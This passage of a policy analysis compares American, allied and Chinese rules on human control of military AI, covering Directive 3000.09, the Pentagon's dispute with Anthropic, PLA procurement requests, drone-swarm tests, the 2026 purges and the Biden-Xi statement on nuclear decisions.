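Other decisions that autumn favoured speed. On 30 September Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, ordered officials to prepare a path towards an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes a plan for a new acquisition process built around rapid testing and fielding. The next day the army's acting secretary called for faster fielding of autonomous systems, including "autonomous fires", by the 2028 financial year. If these plans succeed, the senior reviewers will have many more weapons to assess and will be under more pressure to approve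 them quickly.

American targeting doctrine is also changing, with less publicity. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revised edition that is unclassified but unreleased. The latest public edition dates from 2018. Bloomberg journalists reviewed the new edition, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The new edition's chapter on the future describes present systems as having a "human in the loop" who initiates actions, and predicts a move to systems in which AI initiates them while people monitor. It adds that the speed of war and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

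The American forecast closely resembles the PLA Daily article's prediction of a shift to human-on-the-loop command. It carries more authority because it appears in approved joint doctrine rather than a newspaper.

Pentagon officials responded to the report much as Chinese spokesmen do. One told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions", without defining "critical". The Hindustan Times' *U.S. Was Unprepared for Drone Warfare, Pentagon’s Emil Michael Says* quotes Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, telling a conference that November, "We have to have appropriate human judgment at every level. Period." Neither remark is more precise than Jiang Bin's demand for human control of all relevant weapons. But Michael holds one of the posts whose approval the 2023 directive requires, so outsiders know at least one decision for which he is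 responsible.

### The dispute over commercial AI

In early 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over the uses for which the company would license its models. The dispute was about who may limit the military use of AI. Hoodline's *Trump fast tracks military AI, vows it will not trample rights* (2026) reports that a judge temporarily blocked the Pentagon's designation of the company as a supply-chain risk. But Anthropic was still outside the Pentagon's AI plans in November. Michael called the company a national security risk and said its models had not been hard to give up. The Hindustan Times reports that the department still used Google and OpenAI models and Elon Musk's Grok.

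Anthropic's condition on weapons was stricter than U.S. government policy. Directive 3000.09 allows a fully autonomous lethal weapon if senior officials approve it, whereas the company wanted a clause in a private contract to keep its models out of such weapons regardless of who approved them.

In a June memorandum, the White House ruled out this kind of outside limit. National security agencies must ensure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system that American personnel depend on, or prevent its use. Companies also may not materially change such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the memorandum's policies, as far as the law permits. They can grant exceptions for up to a year but must report each one to two of the president's assistants.

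The government's argument is reasonable. If the air-defence battery used a commercial model to classify tracks, and the supplier switched it off because a salvo seemed to breach the terms of use, people might die because of a decision made outside the chain of command. The rule on changes also helps safety, because an unannounced update could make a tested weapon behave in ways that nobody has tested.

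But these reasons apply mainly to suppliers who interfere with a system after delivery. A supplier who refuses in advance to sell a model for a certain weapon doesn't leave troops without a working system in battle, and the armed forces can buy from someone else. If the government also punishes such refusals, the only limits left are its own, which allow wide discretion. A licence would still be a poor substitute for doctrine, because each company sets its own terms and can drop them when a contract comes up for renewal.

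Beijing used the dispute to present itself as the more responsible power. Yet Americans could follow the dispute in the press and take it to court. Under China's 2025 rules on military information, a similar dispute between the PLA and a Chinese supplier would probably never become public.

### Allied rules

Allied texts range from general promises to instructions for officials. The broadest is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in February 2023. Its final wording dates from that November. The declaration isn't legally binding, and more than 50 states have endorsed it, but China has not. Endorsing states agree to use military AI within a responsible human chain of command, have senior officials oversee the uses with the gravest consequences, test systems rigorously, and be able to switch off systems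 that act in unintended ways. The declaration covers more than Directive 3000.09 because it applies to military AI in general, including decision-support software, but it is far less exact.

In 2021 NATO adopted six AI principles, which it kept when it revised its AI strategy in July 2024: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias reduction. Under "governability", people must be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. NATO calls for "appropriate" interaction between people and machines, which is no clearer than the American wording. The principles name no approving official, because NATO's members buy and control most of the alliance's weapons.

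The first part of Britain's JSP 936, a Ministry of Defence publication on dependable AI, was issued in November 2024 as a directive that the ministry and the armed forces must follow. It turns principles into duties by requiring parts of the ministry to appoint senior officers for responsible AI, and teams to assess ethical risks and gather evidence that a system is safe throughout its life. British policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, but leaves the ministry to decide how much involvement suits a given context.

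Japan is the closest Asian comparison because it faces the PLA directly and its guidelines are recent. In June 2025 its defence ministry issued guidance on using AI responsibly in equipment research and development. Officials first sort projects by risk, according to how far AI affects the equipment's destructive power. High-risk projects then go through a legal and policy review and a technical review. Japan will not develop fully autonomous lethal weapons, and the reviewers check that human responsibility is clear. The guidance deals only with development, so it would not help a Japanese crew decide when to switch a battery to automatic fire.

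The table compares these texts with the Chinese record. "Does not exist" means that a text assigns the matter to nobody or leaves it to individual states. "Not published" means that outsiders cannot tell whether China has a rule.

| | US Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Political Declaration (2023) | Britain's JSP 936 (2024) | NATO principles (2021) | Japan's guidelines (2025) | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
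| Public text | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Papers for the UN; the PLA's joint-operations Guidelines exist but are secret |
| Binding force | Binds the Defense Department | Political promise | Binds the ministry and armed forces | Political commitment | Guides the ministry's research and development | UN papers bind no unit; any PLA rule on approving AI is not published |
| Definition of control | "Appropriate" human judgement, undefined | Human chain of command, no definition | Human involvement suited to the context | "Appropriate" human-machine interaction | Human involvement; no fully autonomous lethal weapons | At the UN, people can suspend a weapon at any time; PLA definition not published |
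| Approving official | Three named posts at each of two stages | Does not exist; "senior officials" oversee | Ministry's own approval system, with senior officers for responsible AI | Does not exist; left to members | Ministry reviewers for high-risk projects | Not published |
| Testing duty | Realistic tests, repeated after changes | Rigorous tests, in general terms | Evidence throughout the system's life | Tests throughout the system's life | Technical review of high-risk projects | Not published |
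| Accountability | Users must take care and obey the law; no division of blame | Human chain of command | Named people answer for systems | Clear human responsibility | Clear human responsibility | Commanders, according to PLA Daily; rule not published |
| Exceptions | Four uses skip senior review; waiver for urgent need | None listed | Checks vary with risk | None listed | Lighter checks for low-risk projects | Not published |

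No Chinese entry in the table reads "does not exist", because nobody outside the PLA can establish that. China has a treaty duty to review the legality of new weapons, so some procedure probably exists. The definitions of control in the table are similar. The American, British and NATO texts all rely on "appropriate" or a near equivalent, and none gives a number of seconds or a rank for approving an individual attack.

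### Two glossaries

Even if China published its rules, foreign readers might misunderstand the terms in them. Since 2019, the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy have brought together experts for an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security. The two teams decided to write separate American and Chinese glossaries so that each side could understand the other's terms. Brookings (2024) published the American glossary in August 2024 and added terms in March 2025 and January 2026. Tsinghua's experts publish their definitions separately. The American experts stress that their own definitions are not official.

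Brookings uses the Directive 3000.09 definition of "autonomous weapon", which includes weapons that an operator can override. In China's 2022 paper to the UN, the trait of autonomy means that no human intervenes or exercises control during the whole task. If the two governments promised to ban autonomous weapons, each using its own definition, the American ban would cover many air defences already in service, while the Chinese ban would cover almost nothing.

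The terms for control also differ. The American experts define "meaningful human control" by three conditions: operators make informed, conscious decisions about using weapons; they know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to be sure that the action is lawful; and designers, testers and trainers have done the work needed for effective control. Washington's directive uses "human judgment" instead, and China's 2022 proposal uses "human control" without "meaningful". Both governments have thus chosen terms that set a lower standard than the experts' definition.

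The White House defines controllability more loosely still, as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". An officer who watched a drone hit the wrong truck and had its software corrected the next day could claim to meet that definition. China is stricter on this point, since it accepts a weapon only if people can suspend it at any time. Directive 3000.09 narrows the gap by incorporating an ethical principle that people must be able to disengage or deactivate systems that show unintended behaviour.

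The American glossary also does not define the steps at which a person would exercise control. Under the heading "Chain of Decision", Brookings lists six steps: target identification, target confirmation, action authorization, decision confirmation, task termination and task reset. The entries that follow define how forces develop, find, identify and validate targets, but not what it means to authorise an action, confirm a decision or end a task. PLA authors leave the same steps vague when they ask commanders to confirm "key events".

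The dialogue has moved from defining terms to discussing policy. Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* includes proposals from an American and a Chinese author for steps the two countries could take on acceptable uses. Officials have so far been less precise. In November 2026 Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said Trump and Xi had agreed that people must take part in military decisions involving AI, and that advanced systems should not decide alone on major operations. Sky News Arabia noted that he did not mention a written agreement, a definition of a major operation or a means of verification. The two governments could also accept this wording and still define "taking part" differently.

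### What outsiders can check, and what Washington can change

Because the American rules are public, outsiders can compare them with what the Pentagon does. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, did this in a report of 14 October 2026. It surveyed ten officials, each involved in a different AI project, about whether they followed six tenets of responsible AI from a 2021 Pentagon memo. The ten projects, out of more than 300 in the department, included tools that identify targets automatically.

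Most of the teams had at least begun to apply the tenets, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). But four of the ten officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. The office that helps teach the tenets had filled three of its ten authorized posts. Ten projects are too few to represent the whole department, and some were at an early stage. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, stressed that the tenets were in a memo, not a formal instruction.

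The findings are unflattering, but they do not show that the PLA follows its principles more faithfully, because no comparable public audit of the PLA exists. The Central Military Commission has its own inspectors, but they do not report to the public.

American openness also has limits. The Pentagon has been "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies Directive 3000.09 to specific weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), so outsiders can read the procedure but seldom see its results. The June memorandum also ordered a classified annex. In November the Hindustan Times reported that Washington had still not released its investigation into a February strike on a girls' school in Iran that killed more than 100 people. Planning for the strike had involved an AI targeting system, so the investigation might show how much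 human judgement the Americans used in practice.

The published rules are also easy to change. Directive 3000.09 is a departmental policy, and a deputy secretary of defence approved the 2023 edition. Trump's memorandum ordered a new edition and, in a single sentence, replaced an earlier presidential memorandum on AI and national security. Congress could make parts of the policy harder to change by putting them into law. In July the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported that a Senate committee had approved rules that would move in that direction, though they need more than committee approval to become law.

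China's thinner public record does not show that its policy on human control is looser than America's. The PLA could have secret rules stricter than the Pentagon's directive, or it could let its batteries fire on their own in situations where the Pentagon would require senior review. Stated American policy permits autonomous fire in air defence, so proof that the PLA does the same would not show a difference between them.

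The comparison does show that outsiders could notice a change in American policy more easily than one in Chinese policy. If the Pentagon deleted the requirement that an operator supervise exempted air defences, anyone could find the deletion by comparing two public editions, unless officials made the change in a classified annex. If the Central Military Commission made the same change in its secret regulations, PLA Daily could keep printing that commanders decide, and foreign readers would have no text that showed the change.

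## Whether purchases and exercises match the texts

The Central Military Commission can keep its rules secret, but it has to tell suppliers what to build and crews what to practise. Purchases, exercises and televised tests are therefore a useful check on the texts. They show fairly well what the PLA wants AI to do, but they reveal much less about who has to approve what it does.

### Nine thousand requests

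The largest body of evidence comes from the Georgetown research centre CSET. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024, in which military buyers invite bids, ask for prices or announce planned purchases. The PLA published them openly partly to reach commercial firms that had not worked for it before. Most requests have small budgets, and many set deadlines of three to six months, which suggests that the buyers were experimenting. The researchers found no requests for major weapons systems.

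To find the requests, the researchers searched a larger collection of procurement documents using keywords and an OpenAI language model, GPT-4.1-mini. They defined "AI-related" broadly to include systems that might use AI, hardware that might run it, and the collection or labelling of data, but not medical systems. The same model translated the documents and extracted the main details. The researchers checked its work on some of the documents, read a large subset themselves and consulted the Chinese originals.

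The study did not count requests by task, because many documents were too vague or covered several tasks at once. We therefore know some of what the PLA asked for, but not how often. The study also left most robots and autonomous vehicles for later papers, although requests for those systems would be the most likely to include a requirement for human approval of a strike.

The table shows some of the requests that bear on who decides.

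| Request | What the system would do | The person's part, as CSET describes it |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor of world events | Gather news and other public data, show events on maps, predict trends | Analyses the situation with the system's support |
| Planning aid | Help with "programmatic planning" in response to major events | Operational-level commanders plan |
| "Collaborative tactical cloud" | Connect reconnaissance and supporting fire with little delay | Not described |
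| Controller for autonomous systems | Coordinate them with software that learns by trial and error | A human or a software agent does the scheduling |
| Control system for aircraft | Control more than 80 airborne assets at once, over more than 320 kilometres | Not described |
| Network display | Turn traffic data into pictures | Operators spot anomalies and make decisions |
| Automatic network defence | Collect data on activity and act against a vulnerability it discovers | Not described |

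Probasco and colleagues report no request that specifies human approval of an attack, but they also don't say that they looked for one. The gaps in the last column may therefore come from their summary rather than from the requests.

The PLA's targeting requests are more informative. American doctrine divides targeting into six steps: finding a target, fixing its location and identity, tracking it, choosing the weapon and the moment, attacking, and assessing the damage. Most of the requests concerned the first three steps, and a few concerned the last. Approval to fire belongs to the fourth and fifth. This is slight evidence that China means to keep commanders in charge, because the machines would do the work that PLA Daily assigns to machines. But we would also expect this pattern if the PLA bought its firing software from established arms makers under classified contracts.

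Nobody has found a public Chinese purchase request that sets an exact requirement for human control, such as making a console show a target for five seconds before the operator can approve the shot. Yet the PLA can write exact specifications. Some buyers wanted cameras with an "erroneous capture rate" below one in ten million that could recognise a face turned 60 degrees away with up to 97 per cent accuracy.

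The request for automatic network defence supports the view that machines will decide. In 2019 Yuan Yun and his colleagues recommended giving command systems authority in this area. But ordinary commercial security software already does some of this work, and fixing a vulnerability in one's own network is very different from choosing whom to attack.

### From a request to a weapon

A request shows that somebody in the PLA wanted a product, but not that a company delivered it, that it worked or that a unit adopted it. If, hypothetically, 60 of 100 requests led to a contract, half of those contracts produced something that worked, and the PLA adopted a third of the working products, only ten requests would have changed how a unit operated.

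Contract awards are stronger evidence because they show that the PLA chose a supplier. CSET's *Machines in the Alleyways* mentions a companion study of 2,857 AI-related defence awards from the same two years. The two sets may cover different projects, and some awards never become public, so dividing 2,857 by 9,000 would not give a success rate. An award also doesn't show whether the product reached a unit, or with what settings.

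CSET's researchers have been somewhat inconsistent about how far the PLA is succeeding in adopting these technologies. In their February 2026 study, they write that they cannot tell. In a Foreign Affairs article the next month, reproduced in QOSHE's *China's AI Arsenal* (2026), they write that their analysis "shows that the PLA is delivering", and give as an example swarms of drones that can identify, track and coordinate attacks on an enemy. The study's wording is safer. They also don't say in the article whether a person would approve the swarm's attacks.

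Other researchers will find these claims hard to check. The requests are no longer online, and CSET withheld references to individual documents because they are sensitive, though it invites readers to contact it with questions.

### One soldier and 200 drones

Televised tests at least show equipment that exists. On 20 January 2026, the state broadcaster CCTV showed a test by the PLA's National University of Defense Technology and said one soldier could control more than 200 drones. Rediff's *One operator, 200 drones* (2026), which relays the South China Morning Post's account, adds that several vehicles launched the fixed-wing drones at the same time. The drones had trained in simulators and real flights. They divided scouting, jamming, decoy and attack roles among themselves, and each could switch roles.

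CCTV described the soldier's job as "control" of the drones, DroneXL (2026) described him as "directing" them, and Military Times wrote that he "supervised" them. "Supervised" is probably closest, because if he divides a minute equally among 200 drones, each gets 0.3 seconds, about as long as a blink.

The table compares this with two other figures. China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a large state-owned defence company, claims that one person can control a swarm of 96 drones. According to EurAsian Times (2026), each launch vehicle in CETC's Atlas system carries 48 drones, and one command vehicle controls up to 96. The third figure is the minimum in the PLA's request for an aircraft control system, assuming one person would operate it.

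| Drones per operator | Attention per drone in each minute | Time to examine every drone for five seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 200 (university test) | 0.3 seconds | 16 minutes 40 seconds |
| 96 (CETC's claim) | About 0.6 seconds | 8 minutes |
| 80 (PLA request) | 0.75 seconds | 6 minutes 40 seconds |
| 12 (for comparison) | 5 seconds | 1 minute |

An operator would spend less time on drones flying over empty fields than on those that had found targets. If 20 drones each found a target in the same minute, he would have three seconds for each. To spend five seconds on each decision, he would have to limit the swarm to 12 strikes a minute.

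A ratio of one operator to 200 drones therefore does not rule out having a human in the loop, although the operator cannot examine 200 separate targets quickly. The software could make every drone circle until he approved its target, but if all 200 found targets together, the last would circle for more than 16 minutes while its target drove away. He could also approve an attack by 50 drones on a parked column of trucks with a single decision.

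This favours the view that machines will choose many of the individual targets, at least in a fast attack by a large swarm. It is also consistent with the view that commanders will stay in charge, if that means setting the mission and being able to call the drones back. The broadcast, as foreign outlets describe it, did not show whether the soldier approved any strikes.

### When the link fails

Jamming is a harder test of human control, because a person cannot supervise a drone after losing the link to it. Xiang Xiaojia, a researcher at the university, told CCTV that the team had developed an anti-jamming algorithm and tested it under electronic interference. According to Rediff, drones with this algorithm can plan their own routes and keep searching an area while an enemy jams them. Xiang mentioned searching but not attacking, and a drone does not need permission to kill in order to keep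 looking for tanks without a link.

CETC's engineers made a bolder claim in a 2026 state television video. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (2026) quotes them as saying that "even with zero signal", the drones can still complete the mission together. If the mission includes attacking targets that the drones find on their own, the human is out of the loop. Such a swarm would also fail the test for acceptable weapons that China set out at the UN, because nobody could suspend it.

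There are more innocent explanations. A person may have approved the targets before the link failed, or the mission may have been reconnaissance. The engineers also work for a company that wants to sell the system, and state television has little reason to ask about its limits. Their claim is still the strongest evidence from Chinese equipment for the view that machines will decide, because it describes a system that keeps working when nobody can intervene.

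Smaller firms sell parts for similar weapons. Xuzhou Shuotai Technology offers a module with "autonomous target recognition" that fits on a small quadcopter. The Foreign Policy Research Institute has trouble seeing a civilian market for it and thinks the company is probably seeking PLA contracts. The offer shows that the PLA could buy such a module, but not whether it has bought any or how it would use them.

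### Drills against many drones at once

The PLA also practises defending against drones, where the question of automatic fire is most urgent. Morris, Gao and Cheng (2026), in *PLA Watch*, describe CCTV footage from 4 January 2026 of a navy unit at the start of its training year. A "blue force" playing the enemy sent in several waves of attack drones at very low altitude, and a "red force" responded with ships' missiles and other interceptors. Morris and colleagues find it most notable that the PLA's annual training requirements now include drone warfare, which is no longer confined to one-off exercises.

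A drill like this closely resembles the salvo of twenty missiles in the earlier example, and would be an obvious occasion to practise switching a battery to automatic fire. It is unclear from the published account whether the crews approved every shot or watched while the system fired.

New weapons could make approval even harder. The Hurricane 3000, a truck-mounted microwave weapon from the state arms maker Norinco, is supposed to disable small drones up to three kilometres away. A drone flying at 50 metres a second would cover that distance in a minute. If 20 arrived together, an operator approving each engagement would have three seconds per drone. Norinco's specifications, as Morris and colleagues summarise them, give the Hurricane's range and the other weapons it can work with, but not the operator's role.

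China's navy has described its use of AI in air defence more modestly. An official military website announced on 30 March 2026 that the frigate Qinzhou was getting an algorithm to reveal blind spots during air-defence engagements, according to Military Times. The algorithm helps the crew see threats, but the announcement does not state whether they must still approve a launch.

These drills and announcements mostly support the sceptics who doubt that open sources can establish what the policy is. A video of a missile leaving a ship does not show whether an officer approved the launch or just did not stop it. The September 2025 parade in Beijing did not show how much control people have over the PLA's drones and uncrewed vehicles either, because the PLA displayed the machines but not their software.

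### Software in place of distrusted officers

Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul argue in the Foreign Affairs article that even if Chinese officers are supposed to decide, their leaders may prefer to rely on software. They write that China's leaders distrust the PLA's chain of command and fear that it would be overmatched in a fast-changing war. Decision-support software could help by anticipating the enemy's movements. They conclude that the PLA "may be tempted" to use such software as an alternative to its inexperienced officers.

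They consider this dangerous because leaders who rely too heavily on software could misread military and diplomatic signals. Some of the requested systems draw on public data, so an enemy could flood social media with false reports or disrupt commercial satellite images. Such an attempt to fool the software might frighten PLA leaders into escalating.

The requests support only part of this argument. They show that the PLA wants decision-support software, but tenders rarely give distrust of officers as a reason for buying it. Armed forces with more experienced officers buy similar systems, including the American Maven Smart System for targeting. The summary of the researchers' February study states as fact that the PLA sees these systems as a way to compensate for weak officers, but the study's conclusions say only that the PLA "may be particularly interested" in using them that way.

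Nouwens (2025), in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, had suggested a related motive. She wrote that the leadership could turn to AI-enabled command to overcome possible disloyalty if corruption among senior officers continued. Good advice may help an inexperienced brigade commander while leaving him his authority, but a disloyal one can ignore it, so his superiors would need software that bypassed him or reported on him.

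Some of the requests are for surveillance software. One buyer wanted to screen the online activity of thousands of people, and another wanted a system to score "personnel" by the dangerous websites they had registered on. Probasco and colleagues could not always tell whether the targets were soldiers or civilians. If they were soldiers, the party would be using AI to strengthen its control over its officers, which suggests that it expects to keep needing them.

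The substitution argument supports the view that machines will gain authority, but mainly in headquarters rather than when weapons are fired. It is also compatible with a human remaining in charge at the top. If Xi's staff used software to plan an operation and sent the orders straight to brigades, the generals in between would lose their say but Xi would not.

### The newspaper and the purges

Lim replies that the PLA's own newspaper rejects replacing commanders with AI. He argues that if AI is taking the place of weakened commanders, the leadership is imposing that change on the PLA against its stated position.

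This shows that the PLA has not endorsed substitution, but it does not refute Bresnick and his colleagues, whose claim is about what leaders may be tempted to do. The purchases also do not clearly contradict PLA Daily, because most of the targeting requests are for software that finds and tracks things, which the newspaper approves of.

Lim sees a sharper contradiction in the purges. On 24 January 2026, four days after CCTV showed the drone swarm, the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of its Joint Staff Department. They were the commission's last two members with substantial operational experience. Five of the six men Xi had appointed to it in 2022 were gone. Liu's post, which is responsible for operational planning, fell vacant for the first time since the Cultural Revolution.

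The vacancies extend well below the commission. When Lim wrote in August 2026, full generals led only two of the regional theatre commands, the Eastern and the Central. He cites an estimate that barely a fifth of the PLA's key leadership posts had permanent holders and nearly half had interim ones. A single meeting of the party's Central Committee could fill the commission's seats. Lim infers that Xi either accepts the damage in exchange for loyalty or sees the commission as largely ceremonial, since he and his staff exercise operational authority anyway.

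The reasons for the purges are uncertain. Official explanations in PLA Daily and People's Daily cite corruption, disloyalty to the chairman's authority and damage to the PLA's ability to fight, according to Tirk (2026). Some analysts suspect that Zhang and Liu clashed with Xi over the pace of modernisation.

Lim thinks Xi purged commanders because he distrusts them and is investing in AI because he hopes machines can make up for their loss. The timing supports only a weaker version of this claim. Xi ordered faster intelligentization in 2017, and the requests CSET studied date from 2023 and 2024, so the PLA was not buying this software to replace Zhang and Liu. A longer-standing distrust of officers could have led Xi to adopt both policies, but he could also have had two separate aims, loyalty and modern equipment.

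The purges weaken the view that experienced commanders will stay in charge. PLA Daily's calls for experienced officers to make the decisions may be sincere, but the leadership is removing those officers. Although a person would still formally make each decision, an acting commander who has watched his superiors disappear may refer every difficult one upwards, or follow the software's recommendation because it is easier to defend afterwards.

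### What the software learns from frightened officers

If Xi does want AI to compensate for his officers, Lim thinks the purges will undermine that effort, because the software will rely on exaggerated reports from frightened officers.

Suppose a missile brigade has 30 launchers, of which only 18 work, and its commander reports that 27 do. A planning system uses the reported numbers to rule out operations that need too many launchers, and recommends one that needs 25 from this brigade. The general who approves the plan can't see the problem on his screen. An experienced general might have known that this commander exaggerates, or telephoned the brigade's engineers.

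According to Lim, the danger lies mainly in systems that use reports written by people, such as readiness assessments, supply data and personnel records. A system that tracks submarines by sonar is much less exposed, because nobody's career depends on the sonar readings. He adds that leaders who distrusted their officers would want the exposed systems most.

CSET's findings suggest that the problem affects only part of what the PLA is buying. Most of the targeting requests involve sensor data, and many of the strategic ones involve news and other public sources, which enemies can manipulate more easily than Chinese colonels can. Lim's warning applies best to requests for tools to allocate resources and plan operations, since a planner has to know what each unit can do.

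Corrupted data would make substitution work badly, but leaders might try it anyway, especially if nobody dared tell them the data were false. Lim's argument is therefore better evidence about the quality of human control than about its extent. A commander's approval of a plan based on 27 launchers keeps him in the loop but provides little protection.

### Obstacles that push in opposite directions

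Chinese experts have named many problems that might make military AI disappoint. Some are reasons to keep people in control, but at least one is a reason to take control away from them. The articles that Bresnick studied date from 2020 to 2022, so they describe the problems from before today's language models.

Distrust of AI is the main reason to keep people in control of it. Chinese military writers complained that nobody could fully explain or predict what neural networks would do, and some feared losing control of them. Others pointed out that testers could not try an autonomous weapon in every situation, and that the PLA lacked standards for such tests. One recommendation was to test each drone alone and then as part of a swarm. An officer who took these warnings seriously would want a person to approve the machine's actions.

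The poor quality of the PLA's data supports the same conclusion. Experts at the Dalian Naval Academy wrote that the PLA recorded some of its data on paper and seldom digitised them. Because China has not fought a recent war, much of the rest came from exercises that were smaller and less intense than combat. Software trained on such data could fail in a real war, and a person would need to notice when it did.

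Poor communications are a reason to give machines more autonomy. Chinese military writers worried that jamming would cut the links between drones and their ground stations, and that underwater vehicles could hardly communicate over long distances. Some recommended better networks, while others wanted more autonomy so that the machines would depend less on the link. An army that distrusts its software but expects to lose contact with its machines has to weigh one risk against the other.

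The university's anti-jamming algorithm and CETC's claim about "zero signal" suggest that by 2026 engineers were pursuing the second solution for at least some drones. The National University of Defense Technology, which ran the 200-drone test, was also the most common author affiliation in Bresnick's 59 articles. The university thus produced many of the warnings and is also building the swarms. The two are consistent, since engineers usually know the faults of what they build.

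AI that commands whole operations seems much further away. Nouwens describes it as a distant goal, held back by political risk, bias, unreliable software, and shortages of trustworthy data and skilled people. PLA researchers hope that better simulations will train inexperienced troops and supply data for a future "command brain". But if officers falsify the exercise results that the simulations are based on, the simulations will be wrong too.

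These obstacles make it likely that people will keep making the major decisions for some years, as we would expect if commanders stay in charge. They are less useful for predicting how small autonomous weapons will be used, because a cheap drone can hit a truck without analyzing the wider campaign.

### How ready the PLA is

Assessments of the PLA's readiness differ widely. *The PLA Is Intended to Fight and Win Wars* (Tirk, 2026) describes a long-running debate in which the most sceptical specialists think that the PLA cannot overcome its cultural and organisational problems, or that its main purpose is to protect the party. *Latest Pentagon Report* (Erickson, 2026) summarises the Pentagon's more favourable assessment of December 2025, which found that the PLA was still progressing towards its 2027 goals, including capabilities against Taiwan, despite the purges.

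Jones, Heginbotham and Byman (2026) concentrate on weaknesses in *Peace Disease*, a more recent assessment based partly on interviews with American, Australian, Indian, Japanese, Philippine and Taiwanese operators who had dealt with the PLA directly. Their November study found that China had improved in almost every area, but that losing so many commanders would probably reduce its effectiveness in combat. They also list falsified training certificates and proficiency reports among the effects of corruption, which supports Lim's concern about the data.

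Two other findings by Jones and colleagues are directly relevant to human control. They think disagreement between a unit's commander and its political commissar could confuse the unit and slow its response. They also expect the PLA to have serious trouble with "dynamic targeting", which means quickly identifying, attacking and assessing unplanned targets.

Slow approval is consistent with the view that people decide whether to fire, since a force that let its machines fire freely would not wait for two officers to agree. But the delay also gives the PLA a strong reason to let machines fire without approval. If an American missile launcher stops for 10 minutes and the officers need 12 to approve a strike, they lose the target. Better sensors would help them find the launcher sooner, but approval would still take 12 minutes.

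The PLA could respond by delegating the decision to fire to a junior officer, letting software make it, or training both officers to decide faster. Of these, better training has the clearest evidence in public reporting from 2026. T2COM's *China Expanding Joint Forces Training Centers and OPFOR* (2026), a US Army assessment from February, concludes that realistic exercises against dedicated opposing forces are rapidly improving the PLA's command and control. Faster officers would reduce the pressure to let machines fire, but even a well-trained operator cannot examine 200 drones in a minute.

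## Human control of nuclear decisions

The argument that people are too slow is weaker for nuclear weapons than for drone swarms, because a leader deciding whether to use nuclear weapons faces one decision rather than 200 in a minute. A mistake would also be far worse. Nuclear use is also the only military decision on which Xi Jinping has joined an American president in a published statement about human control.

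That statement is good evidence that Beijing does not plan to let a machine order a nuclear launch, but much weaker evidence about the software that may determine what information Xi sees and how long he has to decide.

### Thirteen shared words

Xi met President Biden in Lima on 16 November 2024, and each government published its own account in English. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) and the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024) both use the phrase "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024), from China's state news agency Xinhua, adds that the leaders want human control "instead of AI".

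| | American account | Chinese foreign ministry's account | State news agency's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb in the nuclear sentence | "affirmed" | "stressed" | "stressed" |
| Is AI named in that sentence? | No | No | Yes |
| Aims for AI in general | Address risks, improve safety, cooperate, use AI for good | Cooperate, use AI for good | Cooperate, use AI for good |
| Military AI in general | Consider the risks; develop it prudently and responsibly | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

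The two verbs hardly differ, but the Chinese ministry left out the American account's references to AI's risks and to AI safety, as well as a sentence in which both leaders called for prudence in developing military AI. Xi may have agreed to that sentence at the meeting, or American officials may have described the talks more generously than their Chinese counterparts would have. Either way, the only limit on military AI in China's account concerns nuclear weapons. Beijing had asked all states for restraint in military AI three years earlier, so the omission does not show that it opposes prudence.

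The shared wording is also modest. "Maintain" implies that both countries already have human control, so neither has to change anything. In The White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Biden's national security adviser told reporters that the American readout would present the point as an agreement. But in the published text the leaders affirm a need, which is softer than a promise to act.

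Neither government defined "control" or "decision". Suppose a leader signed an order telling a computer to fire if headquarters stopped answering and sensors detected nuclear explosions in the capital. A person would have made the decision, perhaps years in advance, but nobody could stop the launch when it came. The thirteen words do not clearly rule out this hypothetical arrangement.

### From reluctance to agreement

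Beijing had been slow to agree. Sullivan confirmed that Biden and Xi reached no such understanding when they met at Woodside, California, in November 2023. The two governments held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, according to VOV World's *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms* (2024). In September 2024 China declined to endorse the Seoul summit's declaration on military AI, which included human control of nuclear use. GZERO's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* (2024) describes the Lima agreement as following "months of reported resistance".

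The declaration that China declined to sign in September dealt with military AI in general, and China may have objected to parts unrelated to nuclear weapons or to the forum. The headline of Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024) therefore goes too far in suggesting that China rejected the principle of human control over nuclear weapons.

A reporter in Lima asked Sullivan whether and how Beijing's position had changed since Seoul. He replied that he could not speak for Chinese decision-making. When another reporter pressed him, he said only that there had been no agreement at Woodside and that there was one now, and left the press to "fill in the gaps". The Chinese foreign ministry's account does not mention a change in position.

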